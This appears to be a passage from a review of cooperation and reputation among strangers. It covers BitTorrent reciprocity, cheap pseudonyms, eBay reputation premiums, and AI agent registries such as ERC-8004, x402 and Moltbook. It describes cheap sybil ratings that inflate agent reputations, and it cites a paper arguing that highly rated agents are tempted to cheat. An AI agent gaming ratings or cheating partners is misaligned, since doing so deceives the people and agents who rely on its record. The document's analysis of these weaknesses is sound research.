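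Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's own partner had given before that, and one step further back. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this chain to a single step, Claude's improvement weakened and Gemini's disappeared. In CoopEval, by contrast, information about a partner's earlier partners was associated with less cooperation. The format may be part of the reason, since Vallinder and Hughes described the chain in three short sentences, while CoopEval's prompt lays out a branching tree of matches, moves and points that an agent has to interpret before each decision.

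## Observation of systems in use

File-sharing networks have left large records of how often strangers meet again. BitTorrent, a system for downloading large files, splits each file into blocks. The computers downloading a file, known as its swarm, send blocks to one another. Each computer, or peer, uploads mainly to the peers that are sending it data fastest, a form of tit-for-tat. Two peers can trade many blocks during one download, so they can reward and punish each other. Once a peer has the whole file, though, it gains nothing by continuing to upload unless the peers it helps can return the help in a later swarm.

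### How often file sharers meet again

In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2008) followed 55,523 swarms during August 2007. More than 91.5% of the pairs of peers that shared one swarm shared no other that month, even if peers were assumed never to leave a swarm. If peers were assumed to stay for eight hours, fewer than 1% of pairs met again.

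A pair can enforce cooperation by itself only if its chance of meeting again is at least c/b. If that chance is 8.5%, a download has to be worth about 12 times what the uploader gives up, and if it is 1%, 100 times. Some users might still upload because they give up little by sharing spare bandwidth, but Piatek and colleagues estimate that repayment would take tens of thousands of interactions, if it came at all.

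Downloads were slow. The researchers' test clients uploaded 100 kilobytes a second but downloaded a median of only 14. Uploading 100 times as much only about doubled the download speed. A rival network, eDonkey, already kept a lasting record of what each pair had exchanged, but it was no faster. Piatek and colleagues suspect that its users also rarely met twice, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

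### How an intermediary vouches for a stranger

A few peers were far better connected than the rest. Piatek and colleagues found that 97% of all peers were linked either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular peers. They designed a protocol that uses these popular peers as intermediaries. For example, if Alice and Bob have never met but both have dealt with Ivan, Ivan can act as their intermediary.

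1. Alice and Bob exchange lists of up to 2,000 peers that they have come across most often, and find Ivan on both.
2. Bob gives Alice a dated receipt, signed with Ivan's cryptographic key, that shows how much Bob has uploaded and downloaded in dealings with Ivan or on Ivan's recommendation.
3. Alice works out two ratios. She has received 30 megabytes from Ivan or through his recommendations and given 20 in return, so she values his word at 1.5. Bob has given 8 and received 10, so his standing with Ivan is 0.8. The product is 1.2.
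4. Alice uploads to Bob if the product is above 0.9. If they share several intermediaries, she averages the products for up to ten of them.
5. Bob signs for the data, Alice reports the transfer to Ivan, and Ivan moves that much credit from Bob's account to hers.

Alice can now use this credit with anyone else who values Ivan's word, so she doesn't need to meet Bob again. When Piatek and colleagues replayed the recorded meetings, peers typically re-encountered eight of their ten original intermediaries within a few hundred interactions.

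Peers create new credit only by uploading directly to an intermediary, and the 2,000 most popular peers, which act as intermediaries, accounted for only 1.6% of all downloads. To prevent a shortage of credit, intermediaries count each byte they receive directly as 100 bytes. This also rewards them for keeping accounts, because other peers compete to upload to them.

Ivan could still sign false receipts for his friends, though he would first have to become popular by uploading widely. Alice and an accomplice could also report transfers that never happened. The protocol limits the damage by letting Alice pass on only as much credit as she has earned from Ivan directly. Piatek and colleagues don't claim that it stops every attack.

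If every user adopted the protocol, more than 99% of pairs would share at least one possible intermediary. In a trial on 100 computers, the protocol cut the median time to download a 25-megabyte file from 972 to 766 seconds. This improvement came from knowing which peers had fast connections. The trial did not test whether people would upload more to earn credit.

Banning peers that share too little is a blunter remedy, and *BarterCast* (Meulpolder, 2008) describes it as a very strong incentive. It works only if banned peers can't immediately rejoin under a new name.

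### When a new name is free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses when its members can freely change their names. In their model, players pair off at random each round and see everything their partner has done under its current name. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

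Everyone can cooperate, even with newcomers, when names are permanent. If players can get new names for free, a cheat gains 1 and returns in the next round as a newcomer. Wolitzky describes a scheme to deter this, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players defect against them with probability q.

A cheat who takes a new name meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and then loses 2q on average by getting −1 instead of 1 in some of those meetings. It also gives up its own chance to exploit newcomers, which was worth αq. The total loss is (2 − α)q, and the cheat has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game to suffer it. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

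(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If 10% of players leave each round, q has to be about 0.58. The average payoff falls only from 1 to 0.95, but an honest newcomer earns roughly nothing in its first round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better than requiring dues from newcomers in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every round. Dues also waste less than an opening phase in which both partners defect, because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses.

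An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community. A trusted body checks who is applying and then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as one could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members stay anonymous but cannot start again with a clean record.

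### What a seller's name is worth

In a marketplace, a new seller can pay dues by accepting lower prices. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured this discount in *The value of reputation on eBay*. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under the usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay 8.1% of the selling price more for lots under the established name. Ordinary sales records can't isolate this effect, because sellers with good ratings may also have better goods or write better descriptions.

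An 8.1% premium is a modest deterrent. A seller who takes the money and sends nothing gains at most the price of one item. If the seller then has to trade under a new name at an 8.1% discount, the lost income cancels that gain after about 12 sales of similar items. The premium alone would not deter sellers who could rebuild their reputation faster than that, or who already planned to leave the market.

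In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Resnick and colleagues also compared new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative comments had no effect on prices, even though these sellers had few positive comments to offset them. This would be expected if new names are free, since sellers could register again if their feedback made their current name worth less than a new one. But buyers may also have paid little attention to the comments.

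Both experiments compared names within a working rating system. They can't show how many sellers would cheat, or how many buyers would stay away, if eBay had no ratings.

Ratings can also make sellers look better than they are. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it. Users were apparently holding back because they were afraid of getting negative feedback in return. An honest complaint puts the victim's own rating at risk and mainly helps strangers. If the victim keeps quiet, the cheat's record stays clean.

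### Registries for AI agents

Companies are now designing similar institutions for AI agents. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports on a network meant to let agents pay each other and build lasting reputations. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) promotes the Agent Name Service, an identity scheme that Sine's employer, GoDaddy, contributed to. *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes the question of who is really behind an agent that starts a transaction as unresolved. These articles are announcements and proposals, and none of them measures how agents behave.

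Researchers have measured two systems that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for registering and rating agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers its records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The other system, x402, lets software pay for services per use. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 280 days of x402 payments on Base, ending on 23 June.

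| Part of the system | Intended purpose | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity registry | Give each agent a lasting public identity | 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, have a valid file that lists a service |
| Reputation registry | Let clients rate agents they have used | 98.7% to 100% of ratings include no evidence of a payment or task |
| Validation registry | Let independent checkers confirm an agent's work | Not in operation on the three blockchains |
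| x402 payments | Let agents buy services from strangers | 15% of payments go outside any identified group of linked wallets |

Registrations have grown quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 on three blockchains, and a later version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Anyone can register, so these totals are a poor measure of how many agents are working. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations but little activity.

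### Ratings that cost a fraction of a cent

The reputation registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new wallet and rate the agent from there. Letting people create identities for free therefore does more harm here than in Friedman and Resnick's model, where the system records what players did. In the registry, a cheat can use new identities to give itself good ratings as well as to escape a bad record.

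Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, on a scale that ends at 100. To raise the average to a target τ, its owner needs

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. With four ratings averaging 80, four more are enough to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one. On Base, one rating costs about $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

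The registry doesn't enforce a scale of 0 to 100 either. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Some users enter revenue in dollars in the same field that others use for scores, so an overall average may be meaningless.

Xiong and colleagues looked for manipulation by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups. Without these reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. The method may also flag innocent reviewers because, as Ling and colleagues point out, legitimate wallet companies fund many customers' agents from one account. Payment records are a useful second check. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of transfer that x402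 uses, though some of the others may have rated free services.

Even an honestly earned reputation can tempt an agent to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that a highly rated agent attracts more valuable work, which gives it more reason to protect its reputation but also more to gain by cheating. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a cheat could also buy an identity with a good reputation instead of earning one.

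Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores bring agents more business. An owner could test this by repeating the eBay experiment, offering the same service under both a highly rated identity and a new one, then comparing the orders.

### Repeat meetings between deployed agents

The x402 records are weak evidence that agents often meet the same partners, even though they show well over 100 payments per pair of payer and recipient. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments between about 719,000 pairs, but 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop, and another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group.

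The rest may include trade between independent agents, but Ling and colleagues cannot tell how much. Of the $44.1 million paid in total, they could trace only about $188,000 from outside payers to services in the system's public catalogue. How often independent agents meet again therefore remains unknown.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or a completed task with each rating. But an owner can pay itself through a second wallet, and the companies that process x402 payments cover the transaction fee. Covering the fees for all 136.7 million payments cost these companies about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent per payment. Proof of payment would do little unless the registry also limited the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder, as Xiong and colleagues propose.

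Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides more direct evidence of how often agents respond to each other. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied its first three and a half days. Fewer than 0.2% of possible reply links between agents existed, and when one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first about 20% of the time. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, put reciprocity at 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. They also found 91.4% of authors never returned to discussions they had started.

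A reply on Moltbook earns an agent nothing, so staying silent is not defection in the prisoner's dilemma sense. The agents also had no memory between sessions, so they could not practice direct reciprocity, however often they met. Memory kept by the site could have replaced their own, but the agents hardly contributed to it, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

The agents' owners and the site's designers could probably change much of this behaviour. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) cautions that the agents' behaviour reflects goals and prompts written by people. By default, agents fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting a step in that checklist.
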